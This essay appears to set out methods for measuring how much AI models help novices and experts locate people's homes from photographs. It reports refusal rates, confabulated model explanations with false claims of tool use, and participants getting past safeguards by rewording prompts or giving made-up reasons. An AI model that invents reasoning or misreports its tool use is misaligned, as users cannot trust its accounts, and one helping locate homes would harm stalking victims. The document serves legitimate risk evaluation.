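Postma and Ramalho list only AI models and services as entrants, and Lens is not among them. The best models have probably extended their lead over Lens since 2025, given how much they have improved. But Google keeps changing Lens too, and none of the 2026 comparisons described here shows how large the lead is now.

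### Photographs without an answer

People nearly always guess when paid to, whereas models often refuse or fail to finish. GPT-5 gave a usable answer for only 78% of the DoxBench photographs. Luo and colleagues leave unanswered photographs out of the median error but count them as misses in the 564-metre figure, which greatly affects the results for some models. The last column of this table is the success rate for all photographs divided by the share with usable answers.

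| | Usable answers | Median error of those answers | Within 564 m, all photographs | Within 564 m, answered photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 54% | 7.0 km | 12.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 47% |

GPT-4o had the lowest median error of all 13 models, but it answered only about one photograph in eight, presumably the easiest ones. It located no greater share of all the photographs than the online workers did. GPT-5 located more photographs than o4-mini only because it answered more often. The two models had the same success rate on the photographs they answered.

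The other tests handle missing answers differently. GeoGuesser Bench scores them as zero, while any guess scores something. Mao and colleagues found that 45.7% of all the models' championship rounds ended with zero points, mostly because the model used up its steps without answering or said that it did not know. On a separate set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 4,324 points when it answered, but 1,243 when missing answers were counted. Its successor, GPT-5.4, always answered and averaged 4,221. Postma and Ramalho instead list the failures in a note. For example, GeoSeer refused four of the 52 photographs, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly ran out of time on one.

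Each rule is reasonable for ranking models, but none shows how a refusal would affect a person. A user who gets no answer can ask again in different words, try another model or go back to Lens. Luo and colleagues tested something like the first option by taking the photographs that GPT-4o had not answered and instructing it to reason about the visual clues before giving an address. It then answered 74% of them and placed 11.6% within 564 metres. If a user kept GPT-4o's original answers and asked again in this way about the rest, the success rate for all photographs would rise from 6% to roughly 16%, nearly as high as GPT-5's. A less persistent user might give up after the first refusal, and testing the model alone can't show how many would.

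### What a person would add or take away

GPT-5 located 17% of the DoxBench photographs within 564 metres, and the workers located 6%. The 11-point difference would be the uplift if every worker handed in the model's answer. Otherwise, the uplift depends on whether the workers and the model succeed on the same photographs, and on whether a worker whose answer differs from the model's can tell which one is right.

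The next table shows the two extreme cases, using rounded figures and counting a photograph for which GPT-5 gave no answer as a miss. The middle column assumes that GPT-5 locates every photograph the workers can locate. The last column assumes that GPT-5 and the workers never locate the same photograph.

| What workers do with GPT-5's answers | Success rate (uplift) with full overlap | Success rate (uplift) with no overlap |
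| --- | --- | --- |
| Always hand in the model's answer | 17% (+11) | 17% (+11) |
| Always pick the right answer if there is one | 17% (+11) | 23% (+17) |
| Always pick the wrong answer if there is one | 6% (0) | 0% (−6) |

The same two scores are therefore compatible with any uplift from −6 to +17 points. The bottom row is very unlikely, since people would have to be wrong every time. But a real group's uplift could easily be well below 11 points if some members distrust good answers, or well above it if they are good at spotting bad ones.

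There is a little evidence that people and models may find different photographs difficult. Before running their test, the fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 rated how hard each of the ten photographs would be for a person. They rated a street scene in Los Angeles the easiest because it showed a landmark and a readable bus stop sign. It came seventh in the models' combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six models and tools located a photograph from Spain to within a kilometre, although the fact-checkers had rated its difficulty five out of ten. If this pattern is typical, a user with good judgement could do better with a model than either would alone. But these were experienced people's predictions about ten pictures, and nobody checked how novices would have done. Talreja and colleagues also suspect that people and machines together might make the strongest geolocation system,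 but they did not test such a combination.

Good judgement is harder when the model's explanation is unreliable. In the GeoRC experiment, the champions wrote down the clues that led them to each location, and an AI judge scored how well the models' explanations agreed with theirs. The champions' explanations scored an average of 57 out of 100 when compared with each other. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44, and a small open model, Llama 3.2, scored 24. A control text, written by a language model that was given the location but not the picture, scored 18. These scores partly measure resemblance to the champions, so a model that used different but valid clues would lose points. But Talreja and colleagues also found plain errors, including details that were not in the picture and false claims to have used tools. They describe models that jump to a conclusion and then generate reasons to support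 it.

This matters more for a novice than for an expert. An expert who reads that a type of bollard proves the picture is from Austria may know that Slovenia has the same bollards. A novice probably won't, and may spend an hour searching satellite images of the wrong country. Columbia Journalism Review observed that one wrong conclusion often led a model into further errors. A novice who would have found the place through a shop sign could then do worse with the model than without it.

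People can also improve a model's answer by talking to it, which single-prompt tests don't allow. Luo and colleagues simulated this conversation by having one model play the attacker, pick out clues from the photograph and pass them to a second model. For photographs where the second model was already willing to answer, this raised the share of answers within 564 metres by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with having that model look for the clues itself. It made almost no difference for the other photographs. Because a model chose the clues, we can't tell from this whether a novice would point out better clues or useless ones.

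Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* describes an older test, from 2023, that did have a person in the conversation. Dennis Kovtun gave two early chatbots, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard, photographs of Canadian cities and named the city in each. When shown Edmonton's city hall, Bing named a bridge on the other side of downtown, although there was no bridge in the picture. It got the answer right after Kovtun told it that the building had a pyramid-shaped roof and stood on a public square. For a street corner in Ottawa, Bard first suggested Parliament Hill and reached the correct market district only after several corrections. Both chatbots would have failed a single-prompt test, but they partly succeeded with Kovtun's help. However, Kovtun could tell when to object and when to stop because he had taken the photographs and knew the area, an advantage that a novice with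 a stranger's photograph would lack.

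## The attacker and the quantities to estimate

Kovtun could correct the chatbots because he had taken the photographs himself. A stalker can't, but may know the victim's city, have years of her photographs, or have the money to hire an investigator. A model would help stalkers with different knowledge and resources by different amounts, so researchers need to decide whose misuse they are worried about before they recruit participants. They also need to know which decision the result will inform, because that determines what they should compare the model with.

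### Three attackers

AI companies are often vague about which attackers they are concerned about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. The start-up Magic gave an unusually specific description of a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. G42, a company from Abu Dhabi, mentioned "a determined actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang points out that two companies can therefore believe they are measuring the same risk when each is measuring uplift from a different baseline.

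Zhang proposes that researchers write down six things about the attacker in advance: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. The time categories run from under 24 hours to more than six months. Zhang designed the list for weapons and cyber attacks. For geolocation, it needs at least one more item, the attacker's existing knowledge of the victim.

Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who has only public photographs and doesn't know the victim's name. They treat this as a minimum because extra information would make the attack more harmful. But extra information could also make the uplift smaller. For example, a former colleague who knows which city the victim lives in gains nothing from a model's ability to recognise the country.

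The following three attackers cover much of the range.

| | Acquaintance | Determined stalker | Investigator for hire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with | One photograph, and probably the city | Dozens of photographs and everything else the victim has posted | Whatever the client supplies |
| Time | One evening | Weeks or months | A few paid hours or days |
| Skill at geolocation | None | None at first | High |
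| What AI might change | Whether the search succeeds before the acquaintance gives up | How soon it succeeds | How many homes the investigator can find, and at what price |

Researchers can imitate the acquaintance fairly well by giving novices one photograph, the name of the city and a few hours. The stalker is much harder to imitate because he gets better with practice and can test a guess by visiting the place, as the man in Tokyo did, so a wrong guess only wastes a trip. Investigators for hire may not know that their client is a stalker. They could probably find many of the homes without AI, so a study of them should measure speed as well as success.

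Researchers should also specify how far the attacker has already got. In a trial on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) distinguished between help with writing a new plan and help with improving an existing one, and found that results for the two could differ. Similarly, an acquaintance who already suspects a particular street only needs to check it, and a model that is poor at finding streets might still be good at checking a suspected one.

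### The decision

A company about to release a model wants to know what it would add to the models people can already use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of this kind by the developer Reflection. The participants had no science background and at most an undergraduate education. Reflection tested whether Beam helped them more than Kimi K3 did to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Because the sample was small and had a significant outlier, Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't establish even that by itself, since both might help a great deal. Establishing it requires either a group without access to either model or evidence that the participants' plans were all too poor to work.

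Other decisions need different comparisons. A legislator considering whether every chatbot should refuse to locate homes needs a study whose control group has no access to AI. A charity advising people on which photographs to post may mainly want to know how often a novice with AI finds the home, regardless of how much the AI contributes.

How long the decision will last also matters. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people fail to distinguish between how well users do with a model now and how well they would do a few years after its release, when they have had more practice. The difference could be large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often outscored novices using them, so those novices had plenty of room to improve. A company can withdraw a model that it runs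 on its own computers but not one that people have downloaded, so what practised users could do should matter more when it decides whether to release a downloadable model.

### Four groups and an invented example

In the full design, a random half of the novices and a random half of the experts get the model, which makes four cells. Each symbol stands for the percentage of homes that the participants in one cell locate within the harm threshold.

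| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | N0 | N1 |
| Experts | E0 | E1 |

All four groups need the same photographs and the same time limit, and both groups with AI need the same model. Suppose that participants get one photograph of each home and one evening to find it, like the acquaintance. In this invented example, **N0 = 6%, N1 = 15%, E0 = 40% and E1 = 50%**. Researchers can then calculate:

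- Novice uplift, N1 − N0, is 9 percentage points. As a ratio, N1/N0, it is 2.5.
- Expert uplift, E1 − E0, is 10 points, or a ratio of 1.25.
- The share of the expert gap closed, (N1 − N0)/(E0 − N0), is 9/34, or 26%.
- The change in time to a correct answer is the time with AI minus the time without it, for novices and experts separately.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with all four cells. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Each participant answered five questions about making a biological weapon, and specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically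 significant. GPT-4 did not save either group any time.

OpenAI gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain might come from either their expertise or the model. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, so it declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

### How each figure can mislead

The next table shows the running example and three variations on it, all invented. Each variation matches the running example on at least one of the three figures.

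| | N0 | N1 | E0 | Novice uplift | Ratio | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 6% | 15% | 40% | 9 points | 2.5 | 26% |
| Easy photographs | 60% | 69% | 94% | 9 points | 1.15 | 26% |
| Nearly impossible for novices | 0.4% | 1% | 40% | 0.6 points | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| Weak experts | 6% | 15% | 8% | 9 points | 2.5 | 450% |

The uplift in points is the most useful single figure, but it doesn't show whether the homes were safe to begin with. Novices could already find most of the homes from the easy photographs, but hardly any from those in the running example.

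The ratio can be large even when the absolute gain is small, if the control group rarely succeeds. Going from 0.4% to 1% is the same ratio as going from 6% to 15%, but it adds only 6 located homes per 1,000, compared with 90. Some companies nevertheless use ratios to make decisions. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic set a threshold of 2 in advance for its trials with biology experts. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. When the ratio compares success rates, it can't reach 2 if the control group succeeds more than half the time, however good the model is.

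A ratio can also compare odds, meaning successes divided by failures, instead of success rates. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5. In the running example, the ratio of odds would be 2.8, while the ratio of success rates is 2.5.

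The share of the gap closed compares the uplift with something familiar, but it depends heavily on how well the experts perform. If they barely beat the novices, the denominator is close to zero. With E0 at 8%, the share is 450%. If the experts had located one fewer home in every 100, it would be 900%, and if they had located three fewer, it would be minus 900%. A difference of one or two points could easily be luck. Researchers should probably not report the share unless the experts are clearly better than the novices.

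Even when the share of the gap closed is stable, the comparison can be unfair to the experts. On two of the biology tests used by Zhang and colleagues, novices' scores rose with AI from 0.104 to 0.413 and from 0.051 to 0.277, while experts without AI scored 0.310 and 0.222. The novices therefore overtook the experts, closing 150% and 132% of the gap, but they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. Only ten novices took these written tests. No experts took them with AI, so the results don't show whether novices would still be ahead if both groups had it.

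In the running example, novices with AI close 26% of the gap with experts who lack it. But experts can use AI too, and when both groups do, the gap grows from 34 points to 35. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many dangerous-capability thresholds do not specify whether the people in the comparison have AI. In this example, measuring against experts with AI (E1) instead of experts without it (E0) would reduce the share of the gap closed from 26% to 20%.

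The average time to a correct answer can rise even when AI helps. Suppose that novices without AI locate six easy homes out of 100, taking 40 minutes each. With AI, they locate the same six in 20 minutes each and nine harder ones in 90 minutes each. The average time rises from 40 to 62 minutes, although AI halved the time for every home they could already find. A better measure is the percentage of homes that each group has located after 30 minutes, after an hour, and so on.

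For the investigator for hire, speed could matter more than the success rate. If an attempt takes four hours without AI and two hours with it, an investigator who works 40 hours a week can make 20 attempts instead of 10. At the success rates in the example, that means ten homes a week instead of four. The expert uplift of 10 points doesn't account for the time saved.

None of these figures applies directly to the determined stalker, who has more than one photograph. If each photograph gave him an independent chance of success, and he could recognise the right home when he got there, a novice with 10 photographs would have a 46% chance of success without AI and an 80% chance with it, an uplift of 34 points. With 40 photographs, the chances would be 92% and almost 100%, an uplift of only 8 points. Real photographs of one home share many of the same clues, so the chances would grow more slowly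 as photographs were added. Even so, the same model could help a stalker with a large collection of photographs much less than one with only a few.

### Whose uplift matters

Researchers disagree about whether novices or experts should be the main concern, mostly in debates about biological weapons. The best argument for focusing on novices is that there are so many of them. According to *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically difficult, and many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If there were 100 ill-intentioned novices for every ill-intentioned expert, and each targeted one home, the model in the running example would help novices find 90 additional homes for every additional home it helped experts find. Another argument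 for focusing on novices is that an expert who can already do the job doesn't need the model.

The other side replies that the number of actors matters less when an attack has many steps. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Sandberg and Nelson, models an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. It finds that a successful attack with many steps probably came from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 weak actors each have a 50% chance of completing each step and one strong actor has a 95% chance. For a five-step attack, we should expect about 31 successes from the weak actors and 0.8 from the strong one. With 15 steps, those figures fall to 0.03 and 0.46.

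History gives this view some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, had trained scientists and spent roughly $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme, by Zhang's account. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect groups and states. (Nelson is also one of the authors of the chain model.)

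Those who focus on novices can accept the model and still disagree about AI. Sandberg and Nelson also found that weak actors quickly overtake strong ones as the number of steps falls, and people fear that AI will remove steps.

People who worry about experts also argue that experts should benefit from a new model first, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. By the time a trial detects uplift in novices, people with some training may have been getting dangerous help for a year or more. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed a set of laboratory tasks. They suggest that studies of trained researchers may have found more encouraging results because using the models well takes expertise. Novices both with and without AI rated YouTube as more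 helpful than any single model.

This is plausible for laboratory work, but nobody has shown that experts always benefit first. OpenAI's trial can't settle the question because its two groups had different versions of the model, and the other two trials can't because they did not give experts AI. In geolocation, novices could well benefit first, because investigators already have much of the knowledge that a model supplies from memory.

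Finding someone's home also takes far fewer steps than making a biological weapon, so under the chain model the large number of novices should matter more for that task.

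## Recruiting and grading novices and experts

Researchers need to define clearly who counts as a novice and who counts as an expert. Studies have applied the label "novice" to film graduates, biology undergraduates and anonymous online workers, and "expert" is used just as loosely. A few practised investigators among the novices would raise the success rate without AI and could hide some of the uplift. If the experts included a few weak professionals, the baseline would be lower and AI would seem to close more of the gap between novices and experts than it did.

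### Definitions in use

Luo and colleagues limit DoxBench's non-experts to six months' experience. This rule is easy to apply, but months are a poor measure of practice. A keen player could get through 125 GeoGuessr games, the average for Mehta and colleagues' experts, in a few weeks, and so count as an expert in that study and a non-expert in DoxBench. Luo and colleagues also describe the attacker they worry about as "technically proficient", but their definition doesn't require the online workers to be.

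*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* set a stricter limit of two weeks' hands-on experience in three named laboratory techniques. Participants also completed a 30-point survey of their experience, and 84% scored ten or less, but half of the participants came from biological sciences. The sample is therefore suitable for testing whether AI can replace laboratory practice, but less informative about people who have never studied biology.

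Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Researchers have mostly judged professionals by their job and years of experience. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained students who worked with five investigators, whose experience ranged from three to more than eleven years. One investigator, a fact-checker for over five years, brought a case that involved no geolocation, so his years in the job may reveal little about how well he can locate a photograph.

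### A screening test without AI

Asking people how good they are doesn't solve the problem. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants gave a confidence score with each answer. When they were 100% confident, those without AI scored about 0.35 out of 1 on average, and those with AI about 0.45. These ratings are for single answers rather than general ability, but people who can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones have little basis for rating their own skill. Recruits may also lie about their skill, since an advertisement that offers money to novices gives experienced players a reason to claim to be novices.

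A timed test is better. Participants all try to locate the same photographs, without AI and under supervision, and the researchers count how many answers fall within the harm threshold. The photographs should be easier than those in the study. In the running example, novices without AI locate 6% of homes. On a ten-photograph test of that difficulty, more than half of them would score zero, as would about one in nine people who can locate 20%, so a zero would not reliably distinguish the two groups.

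Suppose instead that the test photographs are easy enough for novices to locate 20% of them, trained amateurs 50% and experts 80%. With ten photographs, the researchers call anyone who locates up to three a novice and anyone who locates seven or more an expert. With 20 photographs, the cut-offs are six and 14. The table shows how often the test would grade people correctly if luck were the only source of error.

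| | Chance of locating each photograph | Right grade, 10 photographs | Right grade, 20 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 20% | 88% | 91% |
| Trained amateur | 50% | 66% | 88% |
| Expert | 80% | 88% | 91% |

A test with ten photographs would put a third of the amateurs in the wrong grade. Twenty photographs at ten minutes each take more than three hours, which is a lot to ask of somebody who may not get into the study. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone ten photographs and give ten more only to people whose scores are near a cut-off.

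Some skilled people might fail the screening test on purpose to qualify as novices. Paying for each correct answer and keeping the cut-offs secret would discourage this, and a question about work history would identify some of those who still try. Researchers should also avoid using the screening scores as the expert baseline, because people selected for high scores were partly lucky and will tend to do a little worse on the next set of photographs.

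### Three grades, and where game players fit

Most studies have only two groups, novices and experts, which leaves out people who have practised for a few weeks. They may well be the most likely attackers, because guides to open-source investigation are free and a stalker who keeps trying will improve. This is a guess, since no one has surveyed real attackers' skills, but it's a good enough reason to measure this middle group separately.

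| Grade | Work history | Usual screening score (of 20) | Stands in for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | No training or regular practice | 0–6 | The acquaintance, or the stalker in his first week |
| Trained amateur | A course or regular unpaid practice | 7–13 | The stalker after a month or two |
| Professional investigator | At least a year of regular casework | 14–20 | The investigator for hire |

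A person's test score will sometimes not match their work history. Novices should have to meet both the work-history and test-score conditions, since someone with no training who locates 15 of the 20 photographs is too skilled to count as a novice. It makes more sense to keep all the professionals, because excluding those with low scores would leave a baseline that describes only the best investigators. The researchers can then report the results with and without the low-scoring professionals.

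Trained amateurs are easy to recruit, and novices are easy to train. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained students for half a semester before the students started on real cases. The training began with a two-week introduction, then spent a week on each of five types of task, including geolocation. A screening test before and after such a course would show whether a week on geolocation is enough to move someone up a grade.

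GeoGuessr champions don't belong at the top of this scale. They are a sensible standard for naming a country or region quickly from memory, but they could mislead in either direction as a standard for finding a home with ordinary tools. In the running example, novices with AI close 26% of the gap with investigators. If champions used to working from memory located only 16% of the homes, the same novices would seem to close 90% of the gap. For naming the country, champions could instead make the benefit of AI look smaller. If AI raised novices from 60% to 75%, they would close three quarters of the gap with investigators who score 80%, but less than half of the gap with champions who score 95%.

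These figures are invented. Champions might be excellent at finding homes if they had web access and a few hours to search. The simplest solution is to give them the same screening test as everyone else and report their results separately.

### A fair expert baseline

The experts should work on the same photographs as the novices, with the same scoring and the same time limit. They should use their own tools, because an investigator who has spent years collecting bookmarks and satellite subscriptions would be slower on a borrowed laptop. The gap between experts and novices will then reflect equipment as well as skill, which seems right, since an investigator for hire would bring the equipment too. However, the experts must not use AI for the baseline.

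Choosing the time limit is harder, since real cases take anything from minutes to months. Zhang and colleagues asked their participants for a best guess every 30 minutes, and a geolocation study could do the same. One four-hour session would then produce a baseline for each half-hour mark, and readers could choose the one that suits the attacker they have in mind.

Investigators may also hold back an answer that a stalker would go and check. Researchers could ask them to record when they first have a location they think is probably right, and when they have one they would publish. The earlier time is the one to compare with an attacker's.

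Payment alone may not attract investigators. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues offered $100 for about two and a quarter hours, or roughly $45 an hour, based partly on what freelance journalists charge. Only one of the five investigators accepted the payment. The other four took part anyway, presumably because a room full of students would work on their cases. A baseline test doesn't offer that help, so researchers could instead offer investigators a private report on their performance, or a donation to their organisation if its rules forbid outside pay. Recruiting whole teams would also help, because individuals who answer an advertisement may be unusually keen or have more free time than most.

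Even a well-run human baseline is of little use if the report doesn't explain how it was done, and most reports don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for vision-language models. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, contains a short checklist that would prevent this. It transfers easily to geolocation:

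| What to report | For a geolocation baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Number of people, qualifications and recruitment | How many investigators, their casework and screening scores, and where the researchers found them |
| Performance statistics | The share of homes located within the harm threshold, and how much investigators varied |
| Differences from the test the AI took | Any photographs, hints or extra guesses that only one side had |
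| Testing conditions and resources | Time limit, pay, tools, and the rule on AI |

Under the standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and supply another point of reference, such as expert judgement. Those with one should give a reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same kind of statistic as the model's. This matters in geolocation, where researchers could easily compare a model's average with the best investigator's score.

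### The biology study in which novices overtook experts

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much these details matter. It had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a science background took the written tests over two months, alternating between answering questions with AI and with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did long coding and planning tasks. Most did only one task, either with AI or without it. The AI group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for up to 13 hours on the longest task.

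The 4.16-fold improvement in the odds of a correct answer had a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets. On the other, a virology task, they scored 0.534 and the internet-only group scored 0.582. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of what AI could have contributed.

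Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The table gives some of the comparisons, as scores out of 1.

| Test | Novices with AI | Others without the novices' help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | Experts 0.310; average model alone 0.411 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | Experts 0.222 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | Experts 0.325; best model alone 0.492 |
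| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | Best model alone 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | Best model alone 0.211 |

The experts had not seen the questions before and could use anything except AI and colleagues. They answered in the same format as the novices, marking every correct statement in a list. But they had at most 30 minutes per question, a third of the novices' limit. The novices' scores with AI mostly rose during the session, so the extra time probably helped them. The researchers had the novices' best guesses at 30 minutes, and comparing the experts' answers with those would have been fairer.

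The paper doesn't say how many experts took part, how they were recruited or whether they answered the same questions as the novices, so the baseline would fail the first item on the STREAM checklist. The novices may also have gained expertise during the study. The published allocation implies that each of the ten people answered about 40 hard biology questions over two months, half of them with an AI tutor, which is something like taking a course. Alternating the conditions spreads this practice fairly evenly between AI and internet-only answers, so the practice does little harm to the estimate of uplift, but it does affect the comparison with experts.

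The large uplift is much more convincing than the finding that novices outscored experts, because it doesn't depend on the expert scores. The safest reading of the expert comparison is that novices with AI and plenty of time can outscore experts who have neither. That is still worrying, since an attacker may have plenty of time.

The models' lead over the novices using them is partly due to hindsight, because the researchers could pick the best model after marking the answers, whereas novices had to choose without knowing which was best. On the pathogen test, which compares novices with the average model, the two groups' scores were almost identical. But novices also seem to have wasted good advice. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, roughly half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score better.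 Novices outscored the models on Humanity's Last Exam, although a few participants found some of its questions posted online.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but they counted anyone whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty. Some may have struggled without mentioning it.

### Skill at using AI

Some people are better than others at getting good answers out of a model. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with one of two chatbots. The researchers estimated each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI separately, allowing for question difficulty.

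The correlation between people's ability with AI and their ability without it was only 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This may be too low, because most people answered just three questions without AI, and noisy measurements can hide a relationship. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability without it. A screening test without AI therefore can't identify who will get the most out of the model.

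People who did worse alone gained more from AI on average, though those who did well alone had less room to improve. People whose prompts took account of what the chatbot did and didn't know did better with it, but had no clear advantage when working alone. The researchers inferred this skill from the prompts themselves, so their measure may partly reflect good prompting. The exact correlations may not carry over to a task like finding a balcony, which is a different sort of problem from the multiple-choice questions used in the study.

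Time spent using AI is a poor substitute for a test of how well someone uses it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check for a relationship. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. In addition, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image in eight weeks. A novice who described a photograph in words instead of uploading it would get almost no benefit from a vision-language model.

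A geolocation study could measure participants' skill with the model before assigning them to groups, by having everyone use it on a related task such as working out the year of a street scene. Using a related task avoids giving the control group practice at locating photographs with AI. A short test would be too noisy to grade individuals but good enough to balance the groups.

Balancing the groups for AI skill matters mostly in small studies. Suppose that 12 of 40 novices are good with AI and researchers randomly split the 40 into two groups of 20. About three times in ten, one group will get at least eight of the 12. If that group has the model, the uplift will look too big. To prevent this, researchers can randomise the skilled users and the rest separately, so that each group gets six skilled users. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested this, as well as screening people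 for AI skill at recruitment, adjusting for it in the analysis, and training everyone.

Training is the most debatable of these. The laboratory trial gave all its participants a four-hour introduction to using AI, with general exercises on prompting, images and spotting errors, before assigning them to groups. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that people new to AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Whether to train participants depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. Training suits a company about to release a downloadable model, but it would exaggerate what people can do with a model this month. A study with enough participants could test both conditions by giving the model to two groups and training only one.

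### Pay and motivation

Volunteers have less reason to persist than a real stalker, because they don't care who lives in the flat, and many will want to stop after an hour of comparing rooftops. Bonuses can at least make them try harder. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI, and found that 47 offered a bonus on top of basic pay. Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose. Kaur and colleagues warn that money can replace the stakes of the decision as the main thing participants care about.

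Bonuses seem to improve accuracy, but only slightly. *ChatBench* (2025), the experiment whose data Riedl and Weidmann analysed, compared pilots with and without bonuses. Average accuracy was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons. If bonuses made no difference and the comparisons were independent, 19 or more would favour bonuses about 3% of the time. The comparisons shared participants, so they were not fully independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

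Low motivation probably biases measured uplift upwards in geolocation. Bored volunteers give up during slow tasks, such as searching satellite imagery, that a stalker would continue. A model lets novices skip some of this work, so boredom should lower the control group's success rate more. If better motivation raised the success rate from 6% to 10% for novices without AI, but only from 15% to 16% for those with it, the uplift would fall from nine percentage points to six.

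Performance bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat by using a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues paid most of their written-test participants by the hour with no reward for performance, and argue that this gave them little incentive to cheat, but it also gave them little incentive to do well. Participants in the laboratory trial earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the study, which encourages people to keep attending but not necessarily to get the answer right. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average.

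A bonus for each home located would also give the group with AI more reason to persist. At $20 per home, a novice in the running example could expect to earn $1.20 in an evening without the model and $3 with it. A prize for the top quarter of each group avoids this imbalance, because participants compete only with people who have the same tools.

Researchers can check how much motivation matters by randomly offering half of each group a prize three times as large. If the uplift hardly changes, boredom is probably not distorting it much. If it shrinks, the study has probably overstated what the model would add for a determined attacker. Even a large prize can't reproduce a months-long obsession, or the fear of being caught, which might stop some attackers from trying.

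Framing can correct another difference between volunteers and stalkers. A volunteer who thinks of the task as research may tell the model so, or politely accept its first refusal, while a stalker would lie. The instructions should therefore tell participants that they may say anything to the model, including a made-up reason for wanting the address. Asking them to play a stalker is unnecessary, and it would put off some volunteers and might attract the wrong ones.

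## Controlling which tools each group can use

The choice of tools matters most for the control group, because uplift is the gain over whatever that group had. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described some control groups that had only basic internet search and others that could ask human experts. One interviewee gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot existed, so a study that took autocomplete away from its control group would make Copilot look more useful than it is.

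Something similar happened with geolocation in 2025. In April, reports called ChatGPT's ability to locate photographs "scary". Bellingcat's tests in June made this ability seem much less alarming, largely because they compared the chatbots with an existing reverse image search tool, as The Map Room pointed out.

### Four sets of tools

Suppose researchers extend the running example by randomly assigning each novice one of four sets of tools. The two new results, 1% and 12%, are invented, like the rest.

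| Group | What the novices have | Homes located |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tools | The photograph and a map to mark | 1% |
| Ordinary tools | Web search, reverse image search, maps, street-level and satellite imagery | 6% |
| General AI | Ordinary tools plus a vision-language model | 15% |
| Specialised software | Ordinary tools plus a program built for geolocation | 12% |

Each pair of groups answers a different question:

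- Ordinary tools minus no tools (5 points) is what the web and maps are worth to a novice.
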